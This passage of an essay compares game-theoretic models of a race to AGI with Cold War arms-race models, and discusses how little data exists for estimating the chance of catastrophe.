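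AI modellers also treat safety as something that players choose. Countries in Richardson's model could have more arms or fewer, but they could not make a given stock of arms less likely to cause a war. In the 2013 model, a team can reduce the danger without leaving the race, and a modeller can calculate what would persuade it to do so. Real laboratories have a similar choice. Anthropic, for example, told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

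Commercial competition leaves better records than military competition. Product releases, prices and sales are public or at least measurable, whereas American officials had to guess at the Soviet military budget. But these records don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

AI race models have less history to draw on than Cold War models did. Richardson had three great arms races to study and thought that was too few. Achen and Snidal could at least argue with their critics about real crises. No race to AGI has finished, and the closest substitutes each lack an essential feature. Disk drive makers faced no shared catastrophe, and the atomic bomb project had no commercial market.

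Green objected that Kahn had studied civil defence in a nuclear war although neither had ever existed. Anyone who models the end of an AGI race is also studying something that has never happened. A short record of past races would not help much, since ten safe endings in a row would still be barely compatible with a 26 percent chance of catastrophe in each race. And if AGI is as decisive as many of the models assume, there will be only one race to observe.
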